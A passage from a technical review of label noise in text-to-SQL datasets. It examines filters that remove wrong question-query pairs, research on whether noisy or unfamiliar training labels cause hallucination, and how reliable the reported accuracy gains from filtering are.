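| Llama 3 | 61% | 91% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 93% | 91% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 93% |

By these figures, the verifier removed an estimated 88% of Llama 3's wrong questions and 80% of the human ones, but only about 3 of GPT-4o's 9. GPT-4o had also supplied the training examples, so the verifier had learned to treat its occasional errors as correct. That probably explains part of the difference, though 9 errors is a very small sample. Schwabe and colleagues also note that GPT-4o's mistakes deviated only slightly from the query's meaning, which makes them harder to find.

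The verifier also discarded correct pairs, rejecting about 22% of Llama 3's correct questions and 42% of the correct human ones. One common cause was that the language models sometimes borrowed phrases from the descriptions they were given of the entities in each query. The verifier received only the entities' names, so it treated the unfamiliar phrases as errors. The verifier also tended to approve wrong translations of one complicated type of query.

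Filtering had little effect on the final system. GPT-4o-mini translated 88% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on 500 unfiltered pairs and 89% after 500 filtered ones. The pairs came from GPT-4o, so only about 3% were wrong before filtering, and the filter had little noise to remove.

### Four filters on the same 181 pairs

Most papers on filters use different data and different noise, so their results are hard to compare, but *FALCON* tested four filters on the same 181 synthetic text-to-SQL pairs. People had labeled each pair as aligned (the question matches the query) or misaligned. The published percentages imply that 153 were aligned and 28, or 15.5%, were misaligned.

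One filter is a reward model, which is a verifier that gives each pair a score. To train it, the researchers had Qwen2.5-3B write questions for queries from BIRD and corrupted half of the examples. They did not label the examples by hand but calculated a target score for each one:

$$y = 0.4\,s + 0.6 \times 0.7^{\,n}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the generated question and BIRD's own question, and $n$ is the number of tables, columns or values that the generated question leaves out or gets wrong. Each corruption lowers the score by a further 10%. In the paper's example, the original question asks who gave the worst rating to one film, and the corrupted version names *The Matrix* instead. The two questions have a similarity of 0.67. The corrupted one omits the original film and adds another, so $n$ is 2 and $y$ is 0.56. The corruption penalty lowers the score to 0.51, which is below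 the threshold of 0.6.

The other filters need no labeled examples. In one, Llama-70B tries three times to regenerate the query from the question. Another is the test from *Source2Synth*, for which the researchers fine-tuned the generator, Qwen2.5-3B, on the unfiltered pairs. The last prompts Llama-3-70B to reason about each pair and score how well the query matches the question.

*FALCON* reports three measures. Retention, which the paper calls recall, is the share of aligned pairs that a filter keeps. Specificity is the share of misaligned pairs that the filter removes, which is what recall means for *ROUTE*. F1 combines retention with the share of kept pairs that are aligned. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

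| Filter | F1 | Specificity | Retention | Pairs kept | Misaligned among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 93.7% | 71.4% | 92.8% | 150 | 8 (5.3%) |
| Prompted judge | 91.5% | 28.6% | 95.4% | 166 | 20 (12.0%) |
| Regeneration by Llama-70B | 17.6% | 92.9% | 9.8% | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Reproduction by the fine-tuned generator | 7.5% | 100% | 3.9% | 6 | 0 |
| No filter | 91.6% | 0% | 100% | 181 | 28 (15.5%) |

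The reward model reduced the share of misaligned pairs from 16% to 5.3%, a drop of about two thirds, based on the researchers' own count of 142 aligned and 8 misaligned pairs kept. They report 4%, which fits only if one divides the 8 by the original 181 pairs, giving 4.4%. Roughly two thirds of the pairs the filter deleted were misaligned.

F1 is a misleading measure here. Keeping every pair scores 91.6%, slightly more than the prompted judge, because most of the pairs were already good. The judge improved the data a little, but it missed 20 of the 28 misaligned pairs.

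The two reproduction tests have high specificity only because they rejected nearly every pair. About 16% of the pairs each test deleted were misaligned, the same as in the data as a whole, so deleting pairs at random would have been just as precise. The fine-tuned generator kept only six pairs, and all were aligned, but six pairs picked at random would all be aligned about 36% of the time. Reproduction apparently measured how difficult or ambiguous a question was rather than whether its query was right. *FALCON* generates complex and ambiguous pairs by design, which makes such tests harder to use on its data. Yao and colleagues gained accuracy from a similar filter that used a stronger model and ten attempts.

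The reward model's lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. Its specificity was measured on only 28 misaligned pairs, so the true value could be anywhere from about 53% to 85%. The researchers report each filter at its best threshold, and if they chose the thresholds on these same pairs, the results are somewhat too favorable. Part of the training target is also based on the assumption that BIRD's questions match their queries, but the audits found that some do not.

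### Shared data and shared mistakes

A filter that shares training data or weights with the source of the pairs tends to share that source's mistakes. The best evidence comes from *Q-NL Verifier*, where a verifier trained on GPT-4o's questions caught most errors made by Llama 3 and by people but few made by GPT-4o. *FALCON* fits the pattern in one respect, since its most successful filter used a different model from the generator and learned from different queries, while its least successful filter used the generator itself.

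But independence from the generator was not enough, because Llama-70B was also independent and did badly at both regenerating and judging queries. The reward model had also trained on thousands of deliberately mismatched pairs, and it only had to compare a question with a query, which is easier than writing one. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot separate the effect of independence from the effect of training.

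The discriminator in *ROUTE* trained on mismatches and only has to compare a question with a query, but it is not independent of the gold queries it judges. Dividing the data in half, as Lupidi and colleagues did, would stop it from memorizing the pairs it judges, but it could still learn the annotators' habits, because the same annotators wrote both halves. A discriminator trained on Spider could instead filter BIRD, and vice versa. Different people wrote the two datasets, so such a filter would share only the mistakes that both groups made, though it might also reject correct queries in an unfamiliar style.

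## Whether wrong labels cause hallucination

Qin and colleagues filter the data because, they write, it is "widely recognized" that "noise remains a primary factor contributing to hallucinations in ...". They cite Wretblad and colleagues to show that text-to-SQL datasets contain wrong pairs, but they cite no source for the link to hallucination.

Calling noise the "primary factor" in hallucination combines several claims that need different evidence. Noise is sufficient to cause hallucination if adding wrong labels to good training data makes a model hallucinate more. It is necessary if a model trained only on correct labels would not hallucinate. It is the main cause if it produces more hallucinations than anything else. The case for filtering depends only on sufficiency, and only for the kinds of noise that the filter removes.

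The sentence also doesn't specify where the noise is. A language model first learns from a huge amount of web text, which contains many falsehoods, and only later from question-query pairs. Filtering 16,428 pairs can't undo anything the model learned from the web.

### Targets with no support in the input

Fine-tuning makes every token of the target more likely, whether or not the input supports that token. If a target includes something the model could not have derived from the input, the model can fit it only by learning to write unsupported content.

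An early study of chatbot data, *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), examined three datasets in which people chat about a topic with the help of a short text. Two linguists checked 200 human replies from one of them, Wizard of Wikipedia, and found that 62% contained something the text did not support. This standard is strict because it counts personal opinions and even true facts from elsewhere. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each dataset and had the linguists check the models' replies too. The table gives the share of replies with unsupported content.

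| Replies from | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 reproduced the flaws in its training data and amplified them. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with extra signals that steer it toward supported content, hallucinated much less on Wizard of Wikipedia after training on the same conversations. But 42% of its replies stuck to the text without fitting the conversation, often because they copied long passages. The data and the model evidently both matter. However, Dziri and colleagues had no model trained on clean replies, so their results can't show how much of GPT-2's 81.2% came from the data.

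An earlier study of machine translation did include a clean comparison. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained small models from scratch on 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. They added about 21,000 mismatched pairs, or 12% of the total, to each of four copies of this data, in a different pattern for each copy. They read each model's translations of the same 21 German sentences. The last column gives each model's score on an ordinary test set in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

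| Mismatched pairs added | Translations of the 21 sentences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.65 |
| Random sentences with random translations | 33% hallucinated | 33.75 |
| Many different sentences that share 21 translations | 43% hallucinated, mostly exact copies of a translation from the training data | 33.26 |
| The 21 sentences, each with 1,000 different translations | 76% fell into repeating loops | 34.03 |
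| The 21 sentences, each 1,000 times with the same wrong translation | The model reproduced the wrong translations exactly | 33.89 |

The added pairs are the only difference between these models, so wrong labels are enough to cause hallucination, at least in this setting. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 21 sentences, and they were lower for translation from English to German. The experiment also shows that the pattern of the noise determines the kind of hallucination. The ordinary test score barely changed, and execution accuracy could be just as uninformative about hallucination in SQL.

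These models had no prior knowledge, and their noisy targets were unrelated to the inputs. *ROUTE* starts from pretrained models, and its noisy gold queries are mostly close to correct. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also starts from pretrained models, but in its reading-comprehension test each noisy example had a random answer from another question. Llama-2 7B scored 85.7 after clean fine-tuning, 79.0 with 20% noise, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. The dip at 30% suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. Typing errors in the input did less damage than wrong answers, leaving the score between 83.7 and 86.9.

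But damage to a model is not necessarily hallucination. In a sentiment test from the same work, the model labels a review as positive or negative. With 40% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of a small Qwen2 model fell from 94% to 58%. A model that picks the wrong one of two given labels makes an error, but it doesn't invent anything. Similarly, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a sharp drop in GPT-4o's performance and safety when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect, but that drop is not a count of hallucinations.

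### Wrong answers that agree

Noise can also affect how confident a model is in its mistakes. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) define a "delusion" as a wrong answer that a model gives with more confidence than its average for correct answers. They created delusions with a dataset about fictional entities, so that the model's prior knowledge could not interfere.

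The training set had 27,280 questions, divided evenly among 44 conditions. These combined 11 shares of noise, from 0% to 100%, with four levels of agreement among the wrong answers. Depending on the level, 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the wrong answers to a question were identical, and the rest differed. Each question appeared in 20 variations, and training lasted five epochs.

As the share of noise increased, delusions became more common and accuracy fell. Both happened faster when the wrong answers agreed. When the wrong answers were scattered, more noise led to more hallucinations but fewer delusions, because the model had no single wrong answer to be confident in.

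This matches the earlier calculation about repeated annotation errors. The wrong answer overtakes the correct one at 50% noise if all the wrong labels agree, but only at 80% if a quarter of them do.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found a similar contrast in small models trained from scratch on mathematics. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

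An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% when the errors were random but 48.8% when they all followed one false rule, so in the second case it did not favor the correct solution. But smaller models did not favor it even with random errors, and with one other false rule the correct solution stayed slightly ahead, at 55.6%.

Agreement among errors matters for BIRD because its annotators made the same errors repeatedly. If most gold queries about a forum's posts look up the editor when the question asks for the owner, a model can learn to do the same with high confidence. Such mistakes are also hard to remove later. When Xu and colleagues asked models to reconsider their answers, the models kept delusions more often than other hallucinations. The final models in *ROUTE* review their own queries, but they would probably miss a mistake they had learned with confidence.

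### Correct labels that cause hallucination

If hallucination required wrong labels, training on correct ones would not cause it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on correct answers to factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. The model could already give some of these answers before fine-tuning.

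To find out which ones, before fine-tuning they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. A fact was unknown if all 170 were wrong, and highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten sets.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, but as it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues summarized this in a regression:

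$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is the percentage of test questions answered correctly, $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In that condition, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

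The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. The model's accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. When the training facts were highly known, that accuracy stayed above 98%. Every label in both runs was correct, so hallucination does not require wrong labels.

However, the harm depended on long training. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown facts made almost no difference. Qin and colleagues trained their text-to-SQL models for only two epochs, which may have limited this harm, though epoch counts are hard to compare across models.

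The result also makes it harder to interpret the evidence that wrong labels are enough to cause hallucination. A wrong label is usually an answer the model would not have given, so it is unfamiliar as well as wrong. Experiments that add wrong labels and compare the result with clean training can't separate the effects of these two properties. It would be better to compare wrong labels with correct labels that are equally unfamiliar.

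In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models and investigated the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained the model only on known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

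There were three possible explanations. The model might learn a general tendency to answer without knowledge. It might run out of capacity for new facts. Or the new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of made-up places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a mix of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Intermediate versions were realistic names with one or two parts replaced by random characters. This table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the made-up places and real cities in the model's internal representations before training, where 1 means the same direction.

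| Names of the made-up places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the loss grew to 39 points for realistic names but was at most 4 for random identifiers. A habit of answering without knowledge should have developed with either kind of name, and a lack of capacity should have caused similar losses for both. The results therefore favor interference between similar facts as the cause.

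Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector $k$, and each answer has a vector $u$. One training step on a new fact $j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the score of any answer $y$ to an old question $h$ by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan toward Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. The random identifier has much less overlap with Milan, so the push is weaker.

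Gekhman and colleagues favored the first explanation, partly because the damage in their experiment spread to question types that were not in the training data. The newer test uses only places and countries, so it does not fully explain that spread.

The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose leaves the training data unchanged. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts and keep a frozen copy of it. They then continue training on all the facts with a second term in the loss. In simplified form:

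$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{frozen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second, called self-distillation, uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Self-distillation reduced the drop in performance on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, it reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

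Self-distillation would not replace a noise filter, because a method that lets a model learn unfamiliar facts almost as well as usual would presumably let it learn wrong ones too. But the experiment shows that hallucination can be greatly reduced without removing any labels.

Xu and colleagues also found delusions in a model trained without noise. After ten epochs on 30,271 correct examples, the model still answered 6.8% of the questions wrongly, 206 of them with high confidence. For each of these 206 delusions, an average of 27 training examples had a similar question for which the model's answer was correct. These examples seem to have misled the model. When Xu and colleagues removed such examples and retrained, the error rate fell to 3.8% and the share of delusions fell from 0.7% to 0.1%. Their removal rule, as they describe it, would also have removed the 206 questions themselves, which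 may account for some of the improvement.

### Why error-free data still lead to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a base model must hallucinate even if its training data contains no errors. A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training.

They link writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones, and $\mathrm{err}$ the probability that the model writes a false one. The judging test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of random false ones. The model passes a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges. ("IIV"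 stands for "Is it valid?") Then

$$\mathrm{err} \ \geq\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between two probabilities of drawing a statement above the threshold, one for statements the model writes and one for statements in the training data. Ordinary training tends to make $\delta$ small.

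The proof covers the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. The model accepts a false statement only if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so a model that accepts many false statements also writes them often. If the model rejects many valid statements from the training data, calibration implies that it also often writes statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, so the rest falls on false ones. Adding the bounds from the two cases gives the inequality.

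For a person's birthday, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.005. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the statements in the test, at least 19% of the birthday statements it writes will be false. One person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so the model can't avoid these misjudgments for people whose birthdays it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

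The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, as does an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and colleagues expect real, noisy data to lead to more errors. They list "garbage in, garbage out" as one factor, alongside models that fit the task poorly, problems too hard to compute, and questions unlike the training data.

They also point out that a model can avoid the bound by saying "I don't know", but that most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and no answer earn 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining.

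Both parts of the argument apply to SQL to some extent. Stored values are more like birthdays than column names are, because the model can copy column names from the schema in the prompt. In BIRD's basketball database, for example, a model would have to guess between `'C'`, `'Center'` and other possibilities if the prompt had neither the hint that `C` means "center" nor a sample row for a center. A correct gold query with such a value would train the model to write something that isn't in its prompt, and a filter for wrong pairs would keep that query.

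Execution accuracy also gives no credit for abstaining. If a database has no salary data, a model that declines to answer a question about clients' salaries scores 0, the same as a model that makes up a salary column. The training data also discourage abstaining, since every pair has a gold query. Even if every pair were correct, the model would never see an example of declining.

### Whether noise is the main cause

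None of these experiments measures how many hallucinations come from each cause, so they cannot show that noise is the main one. Reviews don't single out noise either. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) discusses overfitting to narrow data and training on human preferences as causes that arise during fine-tuning. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data and evaluations that reward guessing among the causes. Qin and colleagues are right that noise contributes to hallucination, but researchers do not widely recognize it as the primary factor.

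A more direct objection for text-to-SQL is that the hallucinations Qu and colleagues classified arose without any fine-tuning on noisy pairs, although noise in the web text might have contributed. Fine-tuning on noisy pairs can still add to these hallucinations or fail to correct them.

### What each kind of noisy query teaches

In the translation experiment, each noise pattern produced a different kind of hallucination. We can use the same reasoning to predict which noisy gold queries would make a text-to-SQL model hallucinate. The predictions below use the narrow definition of hallucination, which excludes omissions.

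| Fault in the gold query | What the model learns to do | Predicted hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a requested column | Stop too early | None |
| Leaves out a needed `DISTINCT`, or ignores ties | Write simpler logic than the question needs | None |
| Follows a wrong hint | Trust the hint | None |
| Returns a column nobody asked for | Add real but irrelevant columns | Schema-based |
| Looks up a post's editor instead of its owner | Choose a plausible but wrong column | Schema-based |
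| Filters on a value that the database never stores | Guess at stored values | Schema-based |
| Uses a substitute column for a question with no answer | Write a query even if the data are missing | Schema-based |
| Joins a table that the question does not need | Add needless joins | Logic-based |

The pair about identifier 239 belongs in the first row, since every name and value in its gold query comes from the prompt. Qin and colleagues use this pair to illustrate noise directly after naming hallucination as the reason to remove noise. But while training on the pair teaches the model to omit the income, it also teaches the model to copy real column names, which should, if anything, make invented columns less likely.

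Unanswerable questions are the closest match to the chatbot data, because the input doesn't support the target. A gold query that uses a nonexistent column would be just as harmful, but is easy to find by running it. Zhu and Choi found that unanswerable questions are rare in BIRD.

Judging by the audits, omissions are much more common. However, the most frequent pattern in Jin and Zhu's audit was a query based on a misunderstanding of the schema or data. Some of these queries are omissions, such as one that fails to add up several budget rows, but others use the wrong table or column and could teach a model schema-based hallucination.

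The pairs that the discriminator rejected are similarly mixed. Qin and colleagues print ten of them, and five have clearly wrong gold queries. Three of those five leave out something the question needs, one uses the wrong column, and one returns extra columns. Removing the first three should help a model answer completely, while removing the other two might also reduce hallucination.

Omissions could still cause hallucination indirectly. If gold queries often conflict with their questions in unpredictable ways, a model may learn to rely less on the prompt and more on what it remembers from training. It might then use a column name from a training database in a query for a different database. Correct pairs could also cause this error through the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe, since many databases have similar tables with slightly different column names.

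Researchers could test these predictions using the design of the translation experiment. They could start with a corrected set of pairs, such as Zhu and Choi's, and make several copies, adding omissions to one, wrong columns to another and needless joins to a third, all at the same rate. After fine-tuning the same model on each copy, they would count its hallucinations by type and measure its execution accuracy. If omissions led only to more omissions, removing pairs like the one about identifier 239 would improve accuracy without reducing hallucination. If omissions also led to more invented columns, the indirect effect would be real, and the reasoning in *ROUTE* would apply to a much larger share of the noise in BIRD.

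## What filtering does to query accuracy

Qin and colleagues cited hallucination as their reason for filtering, but they report execution accuracy. They trained Llama3-8B with and without the 898 rejected pairs and tested both versions on the Spider and BIRD development sets.

### Four comparisons with and without the filter

They made the comparison in four settings, combining two ways of training with two ways of answering. The model was trained either only to write queries or, in multitask training, also to do schema linking, correct noise and complete half-written queries. It then either wrote the query in one step or used multi-step prompting, in which it picks out the relevant tables and columns, writes a query, checks and corrects it, and rewrites it if it fails or involves more than two tables.

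| Training | Answering | Spider, without → with filter | Change | BIRD, without → with filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | One go | 82.4 → 83.1 | +0.7 | 53.1 → 52.9 | −0.2 |
| Queries only | Multi-step | 83.8 → 83.5 | −0.3 | 56.0 → 56.1 | +0.1 |
| Multitask | One go | 83.3 → 83.6 | +0.3 | 53.1 → 53.6 | +0.5 |
| Multitask | Multi-step | 84.5 → 86.0 | +1.5 | 57.4 → 57.3 | −0.1 |
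| Average | | | +0.55 | | +0.08 |

Filtering raised the score in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three. For comparison, using multi-step prompting with the filtered multitask model raised its score by 2.4 points on Spider and 3.7 on BIRD.

Qin and colleagues write that filtering "significantly improves the performance on SPIDER" and slightly lowers it on BIRD. They cite only the last setting, which has the largest gain of the eight. The drop on BIRD is one or two questions out of 1,534, which could easily be chance. They attribute it to BIRD's hard or noisy examples, but if noisy pairs lower accuracy on BIRD, removing them should help more there than anywhere else.

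The gain of 1.5 points on Spider amounts to 15 questions out of 1,034. A score $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 1.1 points for these Spider scores and 1.3 for BIRD. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 1.6 points on Spider. By that measure, even the largest gain is about one standard error, and the average gains are far smaller.

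### What a paired test and repeated runs would add

That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Both models answered the same questions, so most of the luck in which questions the test contains affects them equally. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there were 45 such questions on Spider and the filtered model got 30 of them right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If there were 105 and the filtered model got 60 right, the net gain would still be 15 questions, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Qin and colleagues don't report how many such questions there were, so we can't tell from the published scores which case applies.

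A paired test could show that one particular model trained on filtered data beats one trained on unfiltered data, but it would still not account for variation between training runs. Training again on the same data in a different order would also change the score. If the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from chance alone. Averaging five runs of each kind would cut that to about 0.3.

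Repeated runs matter especially here because the eight comparisons come from very few training runs. Multi-step prompting changes only how a model answers, so the table presumably covers only four trained models, two with the filter and two without. The eight changes are therefore not independent evidence.

The experiment also has no control that removes 898 pairs at random. Filtering shortened training by about 5%, and random deletions in Chen and Mueller's tests sometimes changed accuracy more than these filters did.

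A test of this size could easily miss a real but small benefit. If two models differ on 6% of the questions, a paired test needs about 19,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a percentage point. Spider's development set has about an eighteenth as many.

### Filters for reinforcement learning

Yao and colleagues found more consistent gains from dropping synthetic pairs that their best model never solved in ten attempts. They trained by reinforcement learning, where a wrong gold query does its damage differently. For each question, the model writes a group of 16 queries. A query earns 1 if its result matches the gold result, 0.1 if it merely runs, and 0 otherwise. The training method then compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

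$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Queries with a positive $\hat A_i$ become more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

If the gold query is wrong and all 16 queries run but none gives the gold result, every reward is 0.1. No query is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the pair. If one query reproduces the wrong result, its $\hat A_i$ is 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26, even those that answer the question correctly. In reinforcement learning, a wrong pair therefore does harm only when the model sometimes makes the same mistake. In SFT, the wrong query is always the target, so the pair can do considerable damage even if the model never reproduces the wrong result itself.

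Yao and colleagues tested their filter on two sets of extra pairs. The first was the synthetic set for which GPT-4o had filled the empty tables. For the second, a language model wrote new questions for BIRD's databases.

| Model size | Training data | BIRD development set | Spider test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | BIRD and Spider | 64.9 | 86.8 |
| 14 billion | The same, plus all synthetic pairs | 64.6 | 86.4 |
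| 14 billion | The same, plus filtered synthetic pairs | 66.5 | 88.3 |
| 32 billion | BIRD, Spider and filtered synthetic pairs | 64.9 | 87.7 |
| 32 billion | The same, plus all new BIRD questions | 62.5 | 86.1 |
| 32 billion | The same, plus filtered new BIRD questions | 64.9 | 86.8 |

Training on the filtered pairs gave higher accuracy than training on the unfiltered ones in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. With the new BIRD questions, however, filtering only offset the harm from adding them. Even after filtering, the model did no better on BIRD than without them, and slightly worse on Spider. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety and too many examples from the same schemas, not to wrong queries. So part of the filter's benefit may come from removing pairs that were unhelpful for other reasons.

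Yao and colleagues didn't compare training with and without their other filter, which drops gold queries that return empty results. The closest evidence is a comparison with Reasoning-SQL, which started from the same 14-billion-parameter model but used a language model to filter the data. The model trained with the empty-result filter scored 66.5% on BIRD, and Reasoning-SQL scored 64.2%. But Yao and colleagues also used a much simpler reward, so the filter may not explain the difference.

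Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answers in the training data reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics. Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning hardly needs clean labels, partly on the evidence of an earlier experiment in which a model improved substantially after training on answers that were supposedly all wrong. At least 16% of those answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognize a correct answer in a different format. When Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained on the rest, accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with clean data. The gap grew steadily with the noise, from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong. Five modified training algorithms, some of them designed for noisy rewards, did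 about as well as the basic one at 50% noise.

### Keeping the pairs that pull in the right direction

In supervised fine-tuning, the clearest comparison with random deletion comes from Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*. Their method, FROST, doesn't try to judge whether a pair is correct. It asks whether training on a synthetic pair would also help the model with human-written ones. To find out, it keeps a running average $\hat R$ of the gradients from human-written pairs and scores a synthetic pair with gradient $g_i$ by

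$$u_i = \hat R^{\top} g_i$$

A small training step on the synthetic pair reduces the loss on human-written pairs by roughly the step size times $u_i$. If this score is negative, the step increases that loss.

Scores for single pairs are unreliable, so FROST first checks the average score of the whole batch. If that average is within a moderate range of recent batches, the model trains on the full batch. Otherwise, FROST removes the lowest-scoring quarter of the pairs and any with exceptionally high scores. Very high scores are suspect because a large gradient can both raise the score and make the estimate less accurate.

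Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on 8,659 human-written Spider pairs and 34,636 synthetic ones. They set the other selection methods to drop 20.4% of the synthetic pairs, the same share that FROST dropped.

| Synthetic pairs used | Accuracy on Spider's development set |
|---|---|
| None | 57.1% |
| All | 64.8% |
| 20.4% dropped at random | 64.1% |
| GradNorm, which keeps the pairs with the largest gradients | 64.2% |
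| GREATS, which keeps pairs expected to reduce a reference loss | 65.3% |
| FROST | 65.7% |

FROST scored 0.9 points (9 questions) higher than the full set and 1.6 points higher than random deletion. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. GradNorm's poor result fits the earlier calculation that a wrong target can have a larger gradient than a correct one. Adding synthetic data had by far the largest effect in the table, at 7.7 points.

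Nobody counted how many of the dropped pairs were wrong. A correct pair can score badly because it is unlike Spider, and a pair that repeats a mistake Spider's annotators made can score well despite being wrong. FROST keeps every human-written pair and treats their average gradient as the right direction, so it would help little with the problem Qin and colleagues set out to solve.

### Finding wrong pairs with counterexample databases

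Suppose someone asks how many customers live in each place, and the gold query is:

```sql
SELECT Demog.GEOID, COUNT(*)
FROM Demog JOIN Customers ON Demog.GEOID = Customers.GEOID
GROUP BY Demog.GEOID
```

The result is correct for the small customer database because every place there has at least one customer. If a place had no customers, the query would leave it out instead of listing it with a 0. A `LEFT JOIN`, which keeps places without a match, would include it.

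Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, built a tool called SQLDriller that looks for databases which expose such mistakes. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes ten varied candidate queries for the question. The model has no training on Spider or BIRD, so it cannot have learned the annotators' habits from their pairs.
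2. A program that checks whether two queries are equivalent searches for tiny databases on which the candidates and the gold query give different results.
3. GPT-4 reads the rows of each tiny database and works out the answer to the question without writing SQL. It does this five times, and the majority answer counts.
4. Each query gets a point for every database on which its result matches GPT-4's answer. If a candidate scores higher than the gold query, it replaces the gold query.

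The third step works because the databases have only a few rows. In a separate test on such databases, the best language models correctly answered 91% of Spider questions and 83% of BIRD questions.

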